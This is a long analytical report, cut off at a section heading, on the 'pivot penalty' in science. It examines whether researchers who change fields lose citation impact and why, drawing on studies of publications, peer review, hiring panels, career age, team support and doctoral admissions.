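The problem is worst in computer science, because each year's conference proceedings count as a new journal. Suppose a researcher cites papers from only one conference, and over the past three years has cited its 2017, 2018 and 2019 proceedings ten times each. Their new paper cites the 2019 and 2020 proceedings ten times each. The formula gives a pivot size of 0.59, almost the same as the median for all of science in 2020, although the researcher hasn't changed direction. If the conference counted as one journal, the score would be 0.

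The error is systematic, because papers that cite the newest proceedings look like the largest pivots, and in a fast-moving field these are often the papers that do well. This would hide a real penalty or even make it look like a reward. Hill and colleagues offer a similar explanation for three of the ten fields where impact doesn't fall with pivot size: distributed computing, computer hardware, and a category for other computing research. Hit rates in those three rise by only 1.2 to 2.5 points over the full pivot scale.

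Hill and colleagues note that the larger areas of computer science show the usual penalty. But those areas depend on conferences too, so if proceedings distort the slope in the small fields, they presumably also distort it in the large ones. The size of the penalty is therefore less certain in computer science than in other fields. Bao and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of machine learning by comparing titles and abstracts, so the unusual result they found after 2012 doesn't come from how databases label proceedings.

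Visual arts and crafts is the only exception with a strongly significant upward slope. Hill and colleagues suggest that the journal measure fits this field poorly because its scholars publish and cite so many books.

In other fields, the measure could exaggerate the penalty. Many researchers often cite general journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, which publish on every subject. A paper that cites them heavily will look similar to its author's past work even if the topic is new, and it may also attract more citations for other reasons. Sorting references by field largely avoids this problem, because each article in a general journal gets its own field code, and the penalty still appears. Measuring pivots by journal therefore doesn't create the pattern, though it could affect how steep it is.

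Averaging across a team also hides differences between its members, because a paper on which everyone moved halfway scores the same as one on which half the team stayed in their field and the other half came from an entirely different one.

Moving may also lower a good paper's citations because the paper doesn't quite suit readers in either the old field or the new one. Moving would still cause the drop in impact, but the drop alone wouldn't show that the research was worse.

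### Published criticism

The Unjournal, which arranges public reviews of research, obtained one review of the working paper. In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Kao and Reinstein (2025) praise the paper's data and broad reach and list the reviewer's concerns. The reviewer was concerned that the paper hadn't explored the benefits of pivoting enough, that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals want might explain the results, and that the paper measured distance by journals rather than fields.

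The *Nature* article and its supplement address some of these concerns. The penalty is about the same however long citations are counted, and it remains when pivots are measured by field instead of by journal. It has also grown among patents, which journal editors don't select, so changing editorial tastes could have made things harder for newcomers but wouldn't explain all of the growth.

The point about benefits is stronger. Later papers in the new field soon stop counting as pivots, so even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure the penalty for moving but not the benefits.

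Some public responses go further than the evidence. Undark's *The Many Perils of the 'Pivot Penalty'* (2025), an opinion piece, presents the study as exposing a bias in modern science against researchers who explore beyond their field. A *Nature* editorial published alongside the study called for more incentives and encouragement for such researchers, according to Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*. Both responses assume that moving causes the drop in impact, and the charge of bias also assumes that the audience is at fault. If newcomers' work is weaker because they know less, encouragement alone would mostly produce more weak papers.

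### How much of the drop is causal?

Changing direction probably causes part of the drop. The best evidence is the comparison of papers that the same person published in the same year, because it rules out differences in talent and most of the effect of bad years. Side projects and similar differences between papers could explain the whole penalty, but this is unlikely, because they would have to account for a gap of about 5 points in a measure that averages 5%, and also for the penalty among patents.

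The retraction study adds some support for the claim that changing direction lowers impact, since the researchers who had an outside reason to move did move, and their impact fell. But it doesn't show how much of the fall came from moving, and on its own it can't rule out that none of it did. The psychology study is too small, and its numbers too implausible, to add much. During the pandemic, strong researchers with a good reason to move still did worse the further they moved, but those who moved furthest also differed in other ways.

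The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. A loss of 4 to 5 percentage points over the full scale is a better working figure than the 16 points from the retractions. It may be too high because of side projects, or too low because the measure is noisy and people tend to change direction when they have a good idea.

The evidence is weakest for deliberate, lasting moves. The researchers in the retraction study had lost something they were relying on, and many of those who wrote about COVID-19 switched at short notice, with no plan to stay. Someone who spends a year preparing to enter a new field and then works on it full time may lose less impact than either group.

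## Is the penalty due to missing expertise or missing reputation?

Changing direction could lower impact for two main reasons. Newcomers may do weaker work because they don't yet know a field's methods, which approaches have already failed, or which questions specialists consider settled. Or they may do equally good work but get less credit for it, because readers don't recognise their names or doubt that an outsider has much to teach them.

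Research on markets similarly distinguishes between producers' lack of skill and audiences' difficulty in judging their work. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) reviews studies of films, wines and online auctions in which audiences rated things that straddle two categories below things that fit into one. A winemaker who works in two styles may make worse wine because they have less practice in each, or may make good wine that critics mark down because they don't know what to compare it with.

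If missing reputation causes the penalty, the penalty should disappear among readers who already know the author and among people who neither know nor care who did the work. If missing expertise causes it, the penalty should remain in both groups.

### Readers who already know the author

Hill and colleagues tested the reputation explanation by comparing papers that the same person published in the same journal. Suppose a chemist who has written for one journal for years publishes a paper there that draws on literature new to her. The journal's readers still know her name, so if the penalty came only from a missing reputation, the paper should do about as well as her others.

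In the within-researcher comparison for 2005 to 2010, the hit rate fell by 4.1 percentage points over the full pivot scale. Among papers that the same person published in the same journal, it fell by 3.1 points. The slope is 26% flatter, so about three-quarters of the penalty remains.

Comparing a person's papers only with their other papers in the same field, in any journal, doesn't flatten the slope (the fall is 4.3 points). This counts against the reputation explanation, since someone who has published repeatedly in a field should be fairly well known there.

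Reputation's share of the penalty could be well below 26%, because journals differ in quality as well as in readership. If a pivot produces a weaker paper, editors at the best journals will reject it and it will appear somewhere less prominent. Comparing papers within one journal leaves out that part of the loss, even though it has nothing to do with the author's name. Noise in the pivot measure also shrinks the estimated penalty more when papers are compared within a journal, which makes reputation's share look larger than it is.

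It could also be higher, because the test treats papers in the same journal as having the same audience, and one journal can have many sets of readers. A physicist who publishes in a large general journal, first on superconductors and then on epidemics, is unknown to most readers of the second paper.

The penalty also appears among researchers in the first three years of their careers, who have little reputation to leave behind. If readers were only slow to discover unknown authors, the penalty should fade over ten years of citations, but it doesn't.

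### People who don't know the author

Investors' valuations of patents are a good test of the reputation explanation, because investors have little reason to care about an inventor's standing among other inventors, and few will know what the inventor worked on before. Yet share prices imply that they value the patents with the largest pivots about 29% less. Part of the gap may come from differences between companies, since companies that move inventors around may also have patents that are worth less for other reasons.

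Patents also cite high-pivot papers less often. Inventors, their lawyers and patent examiners choose these citations, and most of them are outside the author's academic circle. But they find papers through search engines and colleagues, as academics do, so they are more likely to miss a paper that academics have overlooked.

Neither result is conclusive, but together they make it hard to blame most of the penalty on academics ignoring unfamiliar names.

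### Unusual combinations of sources

Reference lists offer some evidence about how newcomers' papers differ from those of specialists. Hill and colleagues used a method from *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), by Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, which looks at every pair of journals that a paper cites. A paper that cites 20 different journals contains 190 such pairs. Each pair gets a score based on how often papers across science cite the two journals together, compared with how often this would happen by chance:

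**z = (observed frequency − expected frequency) / standard deviation**

A positive score means that researchers often combine the two journals, and a negative score means that they rarely do. Two facts about a paper's scores then describe its reference list:

- **Novelty:** a paper is novel if its 10th-percentile score is below zero. For the paper with 190 pairs, this means that roughly 19 or more of them are rarer than chance.
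- **Conventionality:** a paper is conventional if its median score is in the upper half of all papers.

Hit papers typically build mostly on familiar combinations of earlier work and add a few unusual ones. One plausible reason is that the familiar part connects the paper to problems specialists already care about, and the unusual part gives them something new.

High-pivot papers are more likely than low-pivot papers to contain unusual combinations, so they are often new to science as a whole as well as to their authors. But they are less likely to build on well-established combinations.

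A paper with a pivot size close to 1 cites hardly any of the journals its authors relied on in the previous three years, so most of its unusual pairs must be between journals that are new to them. Authors bringing their old literature with them therefore don't fully explain the unusual pairs. People who don't yet know which works belong together would be expected to produce such pairs, but the pairs could also mean that some large pivots are on subjects with no settled literature.

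If the missing base caused the penalty, the penalty should shrink in comparisons between papers with similar reference lists. Hill and colleagues checked this with papers from 2010, comparing them only within fields. They took papers from the middle of the conventionality range, narrowed that range step by step, and then adjusted for the remaining differences in novelty and conventionality.

| Papers included, by conventionality | Number of papers | Fall in hit rate from pivot size 0 to 1 | Same, adjusted for novelty and conventionality |
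|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 50% | 379,346 | 10.1 points | 9.8 points |
| Middle 20% | 151,646 | 10.4 points | 9.9 points |
| Middle 10% | 75,868 | 10.8 points | 10.2 points |
| Middle 2% | 15,212 | 10.6 points | 10.1 points |

The penalty hardly changes. Among the middle 50% of papers, conventionality predicts hits on its own but adds almost nothing once the regression includes pivot size. More novel papers are still slightly more likely to be hits.

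So high-pivot papers often lack a conventional base, but that doesn't explain why they do worse. A newcomer who cites the right mixture of journals still does worse. This makes reference lists weaker evidence for the expertise explanation than they first appear. Missing expertise could still be the cause, because a person can cite a field's standard works without understanding them well, and much of what specialists know never appears in a reference list. The comparison also leaves out the least conventional papers, which include many of the largest pivots.

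### How reviewers judge work that crosses fields

The reputation explanation would be stronger if reviewers were biased against work from outside their field. Most studies can't test for this bias because they include only published papers. Xiang and colleagues had access to decisions on 128,950 manuscripts, including rejected ones, submitted to 62 Institute of Physics Publishing journals between 2018 and 2022.

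They measured how widely each manuscript ranged across disciplines in two ways, using the title and abstract for its topic and the references for its sources. Manuscripts with topics one standard deviation broader (a typical difference between manuscripts) were 1.2 percentage points less likely to be accepted, while those with sources one standard deviation broader were 0.9 points more likely. Reviewers' recommendations followed the same pattern, with differences of 0.4 points for topic and 0.7 for sources.

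Broad sources also offset the disadvantage of a broad topic. According to the regression results, a manuscript one standard deviation above average in both topic breadth and source breadth was slightly more likely to be accepted than an average one. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a broad question may need equally broad knowledge, or that editors send such papers to reviewers from several disciplines, each of whom expects their own literature to be cited. Journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary or listed under several subjects favoured both kinds of breadth.

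These differences are too small to explain much of the pivot penalty. The chance of acceptance falls by only about 6 percentage points from one end of the topic scale to the other, or about 10 if the breadth of the sources stays the same, whereas preprints with the largest pivots were about a third less likely to reach a journal. The positive result for broad sources also suggests that reviewers don't object to unusual references in themselves, since reference-based measures of interdisciplinarity overlap heavily with Uzzi's measure of novelty.

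The study is only indirect evidence about pivots, because it measures whether a manuscript crosses disciplines and not whether its author has changed direction. A chemist who switches entirely to economics, for example, will write papers that fall within economics alone. The sample also leaves out many rejected manuscripts that never appeared elsewhere, so the real disadvantage of a broad topic may be larger. And Xiang and colleagues couldn't observe quality directly, so they used the authors' publication and citation records as a rough substitute, which leaves open the possibility that manuscripts on broad topics were a little worse.

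### How panels judge people who cross fields

The evidence of bias is stronger when academics judge people instead of papers. *A New Take on the Categorical Imperative* (Fini, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023) studied Italy's 2012 national scientific qualification, which academics needed before a university could appoint them as associate or full professors. Panels of senior academics, one for each of 174 disciplines, assessed 55,497 résumés. The panels were less likely to approve candidates whose work spanned several disciplines.

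A panel could have a good reason to favor candidates with focused records, because someone who has worked in several areas may not be expert in any of them. If panel members can't observe ability directly, a focused record is a useful clue. If this explains the disadvantage, it should be smallest for candidates with the strongest records, because the panel has less reason to doubt them. Earlier research found this pattern in Hollywood, where a varied list of roles hurt novice actors much more than veterans.

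In the Italian panels, by contrast, the disadvantage was greatest for the candidates with the best records, especially in small and distinctive disciplines and when the panel members were very typical of their discipline. Fini and colleagues conclude that the panels were protecting the boundaries of their disciplines. A successful outsider is a greater threat than a mediocre one because they have the standing and resources to change what a discipline works on.

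Part of this could have a more innocent explanation. A strong record built mainly in another discipline is weaker evidence of competence in this one, so the panel might reasonably discount it, which would make multidisciplinary candidates with strong records look harshly treated. But this doesn't readily explain why it mattered how typical the panel members themselves were.

This bias affects careers more directly than citations, because a panel that admits people to a discipline has much more reason to guard it than a researcher deciding whether to cite a useful paper. Researchers who change fields may therefore face a second penalty, in hiring and promotion, that the pivot study doesn't measure.

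### Is the reward system to blame?

The title of *Nature*'s editorial on the pivot study, *Researchers who 'pivot' into new fields should not be given a citation penalty*, makes the penalty sound like something people impose. According to Academica, the editorial argues that researchers should be able to leave their specialism now and then "without a penalty to their career".

This is reasonable as a point about careers. The Italian results suggest that some panels unfairly treat people who cross disciplines. Even a fair committee may penalise them if it relies on recent citation counts, because the harm from a move shows up in those counts several years before any benefit. Universities and funders could change both the unfair treatment and the reliance on recent citations.

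Missing reputation is a much less convincing explanation for the drop in citations. No committee decides how many citations a paper gets, and the same-journal and share-price results suggest that unfair treatment isn't the main cause. A university can choose to overlook a researcher's drop in citations, but that won't make other researchers find the work more useful.

### How much can each explanation carry?

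Weaker work probably accounts for most of the penalty. Based on the same-journal test, a reasonable guess is that reputation accounts for a quarter, though the true share could be close to zero or quite a bit higher. A more direct test would have specialists grade papers by newcomers and insiders without knowing who wrote them, but none of these studies did that.

Work in a new field may be weaker because the researcher lacks expertise or because the work is a side project, and none of the tests above can distinguish these explanations. But for someone who moves deliberately and works full time in the new field, missing expertise is the more likely problem.

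The distinction matters because the remedies are different. A respected specialist can lend a newcomer reputation fairly quickly by recommending their work, inviting them to speak or co-authoring a paper with them. This helps a good paper find readers, but it does little for a paper that answers a question specialists settled years ago.

Knowledge takes longer to acquire, because the newcomer has to learn it or find a collaborator who has it. An established scientist may be especially likely to overlook this problem, because a famous name can draw plenty of attention to their first papers in the new field, whether or not the work is good.

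## Do established scientists lose more than young ones?

The evidence doesn't fully settle whether established scientists lose more than young ones when they change direction. The pivot penalty grows with career age in comparisons between researchers, but not in comparisons among each researcher's own papers. Established scientists might lose more because they leave behind more knowledge and have fewer working years in which to build it up again. But they may also have changed direction before, and can often hire people who already know the new subject.

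### The penalty at different career stages

Hill and colleagues count career age from a researcher's first publication. In one regression on papers from 2010, they let both the hit rate and the pivot penalty change with career age. With age in years, the fitted line is:

**hit rate = 0.102 + 0.00102 × age − (0.0644 + 0.00105 × age) × pivot size**

At the start of a scientist's career, the hit rate falls by 6.4 percentage points as pivot size goes from 0 to 1. Each year of experience adds about a tenth of a point to that fall, so after 20 years the penalty is about a third larger.

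| Years since first paper | Hit rate at pivot size 0 | Hit rate at pivot size 1 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 3.8% | 6.4 points |
| 10 | 11.2% | 3.7% | 7.5 points |
| 20 | 12.2% | 3.7% | 8.5 points |
| 30 | 13.3% | 3.7% | 9.6 points |

Senior researchers lose more than junior ones only because they start from a higher hit rate. Among researchers who stay in their area, 20 years of experience adds two hits per hundred papers on these figures. After a complete change of literature, senior and junior researchers both have a hit rate of about 3.7%.

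Most moves are smaller than that. For a step from 0.5 to 0.7, the average change of broad field, the researcher with 20 years' experience loses 1.7 percentage points and the beginner loses 1.3. The senior researcher's hit rate is still slightly higher afterwards (6.3% against 5.7%).

This regression compares different people, though, and those still publishing after 20 years are not a fair sample of those who started, because many with weak records have left research by then. SciTechDaily quotes Gerald Marschke, who co-wrote *Publish or Perish* (2022), a study of this attrition, as calling older scientists "the ones who have stood the test of time". If the scientists who remain do especially well in their own areas, the gap between staying and moving will widen with career age even if no individual's penalty changes.

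The within-researcher comparison avoids most of this, and the pattern reverses. Over the full pivot scale, the hit rate falls by 5.0 points for researchers in their first three years, 3.7 points for those in years four to nine, and 3.1 points for those with ten years or more. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups could easily be chance, since its margin of error is about 2.6 points either way, but there is no sign here that established researchers lose more.

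One possible reason for the steep early penalty is that a beginner's first papers often belong to a supervisor's line of research. Leaving that line can mean losing access to the supervisor's equipment, data and advice.

These comparisons leave out the most prolific senior scientists, who may have the most to lose from a move. To keep the three groups similar, Hill and colleagues included only people who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years, which is a lot for a doctoral student but not much for the head of a large laboratory.

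Older scientists sometimes change topics too. In 82% of fields, the researchers who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 were on average further into their careers than those who didn't. This is partly because people who publish more have more chances to write at least one such paper, and output tends to be higher later in a career.

### Switching before there is a career to lose

If the penalty came mostly from abandoning what a researcher has built up, people who switch at the start of their careers should escape it. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* tests this with 171,347 doctoral applications to one large American public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant was switching subjects.

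The study scores the distance between two subjects from 0 to 1, based on how much the wording of their papers' abstracts differs. A move from physics to astronomy scores 0.32, close to the average switch of 0.305, while one from psychology to neuroscience scores 0.64. These scores aren't comparable with pivot sizes.

Switchers had lower undergraduate grades, averaging about 3.53 on a four-point scale against 3.61 for other applicants. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* finds that, after adjusting for grades, test scores, the standing of the applicant's university and personal characteristics, the average switch is associated with a 0.80 percentage point lower chance of admission. The university accepted 15.0% of applicants, so this is a relative difference of 5.3%.

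That disadvantage is real but small. A grade average 0.06 lower is associated with a loss of about the same size, while having taken part in a summer research programme or something similar is associated with a gain of 8 points, ten times as much. Committees did not clearly penalise longer moves more than shorter ones. Before any adjustment, applicants making shorter switches were 1.4 points less likely to get in than those staying in their subject, and applicants making longer switches were 1.2 points less likely. A recommender from the new field may reduce the disadvantage.

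Switchers remained at a disadvantage after admission. At any given time, enrolled students who had made an average switch were graduating at a rate 10.7% lower than students who hadn't switched. For example, if 20% of the remaining students who had stayed in their subject finished in a particular year, about 18% of the remaining switchers would. Some of the others would finish later, so the figure doesn't mean that 10.7% fewer switchers ever graduated. The estimate is imprecise, and a true difference anywhere from about 1% to 19% would fit the data.

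Switchers published about as many papers as other students, and their papers received about as many citations. But these measures are crude, because the study searched a publication database for each student's name and treated the 28% it couldn't find as having published nothing. Wrongly counting students as unpublished makes real differences between the groups harder to detect.

There is also a selection problem, which *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* acknowledges. The study includes only students who were admitted and enrolled. Suppose a chemistry department judges applicants on preparation and promise together. An applicant with a chemistry degree starts ahead on preparation, so an applicant with an economics degree needs more promise to get in. The admitted economists will then be more promising than the admitted chemists and may do just as well even if switching set them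 back, in which case comparing the two groups would hide the harm.

This bias is probably modest. Switching hurt an applicant's chances only about as much as a slightly lower grade average, so admitted switchers didn't have to be much better than everyone else. The graduation results may also be biased in the other direction, because people who are restless or unsure what to study may be more likely both to switch subjects and to leave without a degree. The study does not claim that switching caused the slower graduation.

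Even so, these applicants did a little worse, though they had hardly any expertise, contacts or standing to give up. Part of the penalty for changing fields must therefore come from entering the new one, and that part affects scientists of any age. The similar publication records also fit the idea that several years of supervised, full-time training can close most of the gap, though the crude measure makes this uncertain. Established scientists who change fields seldom get such training.

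### Disruption and novelty

Scientists might also become less original as they get older, whatever they work on. Cui, Lin and colleagues examined this in *Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation* (*Science*, 2026), using the careers of 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. They distinguished two kinds of originality, as Steimer (2026) explains in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*. Novelty, as before, means unusual combinations of earlier work. Disruption means replacing the work a paper builds on, so that later researchers cite the paper without citing its sources.

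The usual formula for disruption sorts later papers into three groups:

**disruption = (i − j) / (i + j + k)**

Here *i* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *j* is the number that cite both, and *k* is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a paper has 30 citations, 20 from papers that cite none of its references and 10 from papers that also cite them, and another 70 papers cite only the references. The score is (20 − 10) / 100, or 0.1. If all 30 citing papers had also cited the references, the score would be −0.3, even though the paper would have the same number of citations.

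Cui, Lin and colleagues found that as scientists' careers progress, they make more new connections between existing ideas (novelty) but become less likely to displace those ideas (disruption). This helps explain why earlier research on age and creativity gave such mixed results, since the answer depends on which kind of creativity a study measures.

The decline in disruption is weaker evidence against older scientists than it sounds. A paper can displace its sources without overturning them, for instance by putting several earlier results in a more general form that later authors find easier to cite. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) argues that the disruption index may mostly measure this kind of generalization rather than the ability to produce foundational work. But in its reanalysis, which counted citations over at least ten years, scientists'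 scores still declined with career age on all four related measures it compared, most strongly on the two based on disruption.

The choice of references may also explain some of the decline. Many later papers will also cite older, well-known works, so scientists who cite them raise *j* and *k* and lower their disruption score, whatever the new paper contains.

Neither measure is direct evidence about the pivot penalty. A chemist's papers might become less disruptive over 30 years in chemistry without any increase in the penalty for moving to biology. The findings matter for pivots mainly if scientists keep the habits behind them when they change fields.

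### Attachment to early reading

The best-documented habit is a preference for the literature of one's youth. *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), an earlier preprint from members of the same team, followed 1.1 million scientists who had published for at least 20 years. Over a 40-year career, the average age of the works they cited rose from eight years to twelve, and the share that were at least ten years old rose from 25% to 40%. The works they cited most over their careers tended to date from just before their own first paper. Raiyan Abdul Baten, a computational social scientist, puts the typical date at about two years before that paper, according to The Jerusalem Post.

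The 2026 study calls this the nostalgia effect and reports the same rough rate, with scientists' references getting about one month older per career year. If scientists cited only what they had read as students, their references would get twelve months older every year, so even senior scientists keep replacing most of what they cite.

The effect is also small compared with the differences between fields. The average reference is 12.7 years old in mathematics and 7.1 in computer science. Twenty years of a career add about two years to the average age of a scientist's references, roughly a third of that gap. A mathematician who moved into computer science and adopted its citation habits would lower that average by far more than a whole career had raised it.

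This complicates one of the preprint's more hopeful results. Scientists who took up new topics cited newer work than those who didn't, as did those who changed institutions or worked with younger co-authors. Changing subject may keep people up to date, but some of the difference must arise because the literature on new topics tends to be recent, and people who like new ideas may also be more willing to change topics.

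A more worrying finding is that scientists criticise other people's work more as they age. The share of their papers containing at least one critical citation rose by about 15% over 30 years, and the targets were disproportionately younger scientists. Cui, Wu and Evans see this as older scientists defending their fields against new ideas. Their evidence is weaker than that description suggests, because they counted any citation that compared or contrasted two pieces of work as critical, including routine comparisons of results. Cui, Lin and colleagues later used a stricter definition, under which the sentence had to challenge the cited work or express a different view. Two trained readers used this definition to label 20,000 sentences, and senior scientists who checked a sample of 100 agreed with 89% of the labels.

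In *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008), the literature that professors cited became more recent between the ages of 28 and 40 and older only from 41 onwards. Not all studies, then, show attachment to old work growing steadily from the start of a career. Average impact also fell until about 50 and then rose. The study compared professors of different ages rather than tracking the same people over time, so the late rise may reflect who was still publishing. But if the turning point at around 40 is real, scientists in early mid-career are the most up to date.

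Individual scientists also differ widely from these averages. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) separates generalists from specialists by how they move between fields over a career, using a measure designed to be independent of age and productivity. Specialists showed the familiar decline in innovation, while generalists kept making innovative contributions throughout their careers and were less tied to the literature of their training.

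This may be because people who are good at entering new fields are more likely to keep doing it, rather than because changing fields keeps a scientist inventive. A generalist who has moved repeatedly since the age of 30 has also had a lot of practice, so the generalists' record is weak evidence of how a specialist's first large move at 55 will go.

### What seniority changes

Job security makes poor results easier to survive, though it doesn't improve the work someone does in a new field. A tenured professor can publish little-read papers for three years and keep the job, while a researcher on a two-year contract who does the same may not get another contract. Because the same drop in hit rate can end one person's career and only inconvenience another, a younger scientist's caution is not evidence of a larger pivot penalty.

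Senior scientists also tend to have more money and staff, but often have less time. Those who run a group spend more of their week on management, administration and reviewing, and Steimer reports that Cui, Lin and colleagues see this as one reason why senior scientists update their reading less often. For someone changing fields, the lack of time may be a bigger obstacle than any loss of ability. A doctoral student can spend a year mostly reading, while a professor who keeps the old laboratory running may have to study the new subject in the evenings.

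Success also makes it harder to leave a field. James Evans, one of the study's authors, compares famous scientists to ageing musicians whose fans want to hear the old hits. The preprint offers some support for this. Scientists whose most cited paper came within the first five years of their careers moved towards older literature faster than those whose most cited paper came after 20 years. Successful scientists keep getting invitations, students and grants for their old topic, which gives them reasons to put off a new one.

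Senior scientists who change fields usually bring collaborators with them. Their preferences shape what those collaborators cite, so a group leader with an outdated understanding of the new field may pass it on to younger colleagues who would otherwise have read more widely. A beginner with the same misconceptions mostly harms their own papers.

The number of working years left may matter more than any of this, because the benefits of a move come later than the penalty. A scientist who spends three years learning a new field at 35 has perhaps 30 more years to use it. At 60, those three years might be a third of the scientist's remaining career, so the benefits have to come sooner for the move to be worthwhile, even if the first few papers suffer no more than a younger scientist's would.

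## Which conditions soften the penalty?

A scientist who changes direction with a strong team will probably do better than one who does so alone. But a strong team also helps people who stay in their field, so it may improve the new work without reducing the pivot penalty. The penalty shrinks only if support narrows the gap between small and large pivots, rather than helping papers by a similar amount at every pivot size.

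### Level and slope

Suppose the hit rate falls by 5 percentage points over the full pivot scale, roughly as it does among a researcher's own papers. The other figures in this table are invented:

| | Hit rate at pivot size 0.2 | Hit rate at pivot size 0.8 | Cost of the larger move |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 6.5% | 3.5% | 3 points |
| Support that raises the level by 4 points | 10.5% | 7.5% | 3 points |
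| Support that halves the slope | 7.0% | 5.5% | 1.5 points |

When support raises performance but leaves the pivot penalty unchanged, a large pivot with support (7.5%) still does better than a small one without it (6.5%). A successful, well-supported pivot therefore doesn't prove that support reduces the penalty.

If the same support is available in both fields, only a flatter slope narrows the gap between moving and staying. If it is available only in the new field, perhaps because a funder there wants newcomers, a higher level can more than offset the penalty for moving. But a scientist who has strong support in their current field and moves without it would go from 10.5% to 3.5%. Of that 7-point loss, 3 points would come from changing direction and 4 from losing the support.

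The supplement to the pivot study contains a real difference in level that leaves the slope alone. Hill and colleagues fitted a line to papers from 2010 several times, each time including only papers with longer reference lists:

| Minimum number of references | Hit rate at pivot size 0 | Hit rate at pivot size 1 | Fall | Share of hits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.1% | 2.2% | 6.9 points | 76% |
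| 15 | 10.3% | 3.2% | 7.1 points | 69% |
| 20 | 10.9% | 3.8% | 7.1 points | 66% |
| 30 | 11.9% | 5.0% | 6.9 points | 58% |
| 50 | 15.1% | 8.1% | 7.0 points | 46% |

In the table, papers with at least 50 references that draw on an entirely new literature become hits almost as often as papers in the full sample that keep to the old one. Within each group, though, the hit rate is about 7 percentage points lower for papers that make the full move. The higher hit rate among papers with long reference lists doesn't mean that adding references will make a paper a hit, because many of the longest lists belong to reviews, which people cite for other reasons.

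In proportional terms, the loss shrinks from three-quarters of the hits to less than half. This happens whenever the overall hit rate rises and the fall in percentage points stays the same, so a proportional figure can make it look as if support has reduced the fall when it has only raised the overall rate. Percentage points are safer for comparing conditions.

### Larger teams and new co-authors

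If newcomers mainly lack expertise, working with people who have it should help. Researchers seem to have tried this during the pandemic. COVID-19 papers averaged 1.5 more authors than was usual in their fields, a 28% increase, and their teams were larger in 77% of fields. Researchers on these papers also worked unusually often with people they had never published with before.

To test whether larger teams or new co-authors soften the penalty, Hill and colleagues split papers from 2020 at the median team size, then at the median number of new co-authors, and plotted impact against pivot size for each half. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors had higher impact, but impact fell as pivot size rose in every group.

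The penalty remains substantial after adjusting jointly for team size, new co-authors, funding, career age and the authors' earlier impact. The method first predicts each paper's pivot size and impact from these characteristics. Papers that pivoted further than predicted also tended to have less impact than predicted. So large pivots don't do worse merely because small, inexperienced or unfunded teams make them.

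This is reasonable evidence that larger teams and new co-authors are associated with a higher level of impact, though part of the reason may be that promising projects attract more people. It is weaker evidence about the slope, because a penalty that appears in both halves of the sample could still be steeper in one of them. The impact score for these 2020 papers is again the past hit rate of their journals, so a well-known co-author might raise a paper's score by helping it into a better journal without making it more useful.

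The expected hit rate also depends on how many of a team's members are newcomers, because pivot size is averaged across the team. The earlier example of four specialists and one newcomer had an average pivot size of 0.34, which gives an expected hit rate of 6.7% on the line for all papers from 2010. A team of five such newcomers would average 0.9, which gives 2.9%.

A team made up entirely of newcomers can be the same size as a team of specialists that one newcomer has joined. If working with specialists is what helps a newcomer, large teams whose members have all moved far should do worse than large teams whose members mostly haven't, and Hill and colleagues found that they do. A penalty among large teams is therefore no evidence against joining specialists, but it does suggest that outsiders can't make up for their inexperience by working together in large numbers.

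The results for new co-authors have a similar limitation. Among 951,000 papers from 2020 with exactly five authors, the most common number of new co-authors was zero, and average pivot size rose with the number of new co-authors. Researchers who take up a distant subject may look for new colleagues to help them, or a new colleague may have drawn them to the subject.

But a new co-author isn't necessarily an expert on the paper's subject. For example, two physicists with no background in epidemiology might write their first paper together about epidemics. Hill and colleagues recorded whether new co-authors came from the researcher's own field or institution, but a co-author from another field might still come from a third field instead of the one the researcher is entering. The comparison between teams with and without new co-authors doesn't separate specialists in the new field from other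 new co-authors, so it may understate how much a well-chosen specialist helps.

### Specialists from the new field

*Paradise of Novelty—Or Loss of Human Capital?* (Arts and Fleming, 2018) describes a trade-off for inventors who enter a new field. They encounter knowledge that might make their inventions more novel, but they lack experience in the field. Working with a specialist should improve this trade-off, because the specialist can supply the missing experience and the newcomer still has their outside knowledge.

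*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, the doctoral admissions study, tests the effect of a connection to the target field more specifically by comparing applicants who had a recommender from the field they were applying to with applicants who didn't. Without such a recommender, the chance of admission fell by 3.5 percentage points for each full unit of distance between the old subject and the new one. With one, the drop was 0.9 points, or 74% smaller.

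Having a recommender from the target field also raised the level. Among applicants who stayed in their subject, it went with a chance of admission 1.1 points higher. For an average switch, which covers a distance of 0.305, the two effects combine as follows:

| Change in the chance of admission, in percentage points | Stayed in the same subject | Made an average switch | Cost of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
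| No recommender from the target field | 0 (baseline) | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| Recommender from the target field | +1.1 | +0.8 | 0.3 |

An applicant who switched fields and had a recommender from the new field therefore had a slightly better chance than an otherwise similar applicant who stayed in their field but had no recommender from it.

The flatter slope is less certain than the 74% figure makes it seem. On the study's main measure of distance, the estimate isn't statistically significant, and the data fit anything from no help to an effect large enough to cancel the penalty. The result is significant on the two other measures. One records only whether the subject changed, and the other is based on how often applicants move between each pair of subjects.

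It is also unclear how many of these recommenders were new contacts. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* sorts recommenders into 27 broad fields, one of which covers both physics and astronomy. A physics graduate applying to study astronomy could get a letter from her own physics professor, who would count as a recommender from the target field. Some of the apparent benefit may arise because committees don't mind switches between neighbouring subjects. The distance measure should account for part of this, but probably not all.

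Even a letter from someone truly in the new field may help an applicant for different reasons. It may give an unknown applicant credibility, which would help with the reputation part of the penalty. Or it may show that the applicant has already spent a summer in a laboratory there and knows something about the work, which would help with the expertise part. Admission is also a judgment about a person, so the result doesn't show that a specialist's support makes the newcomer's research better.

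Applicants can still learn something practical from it. Working with someone in the new field before applying is useful whichever explanation is right.

### Staying in the new field

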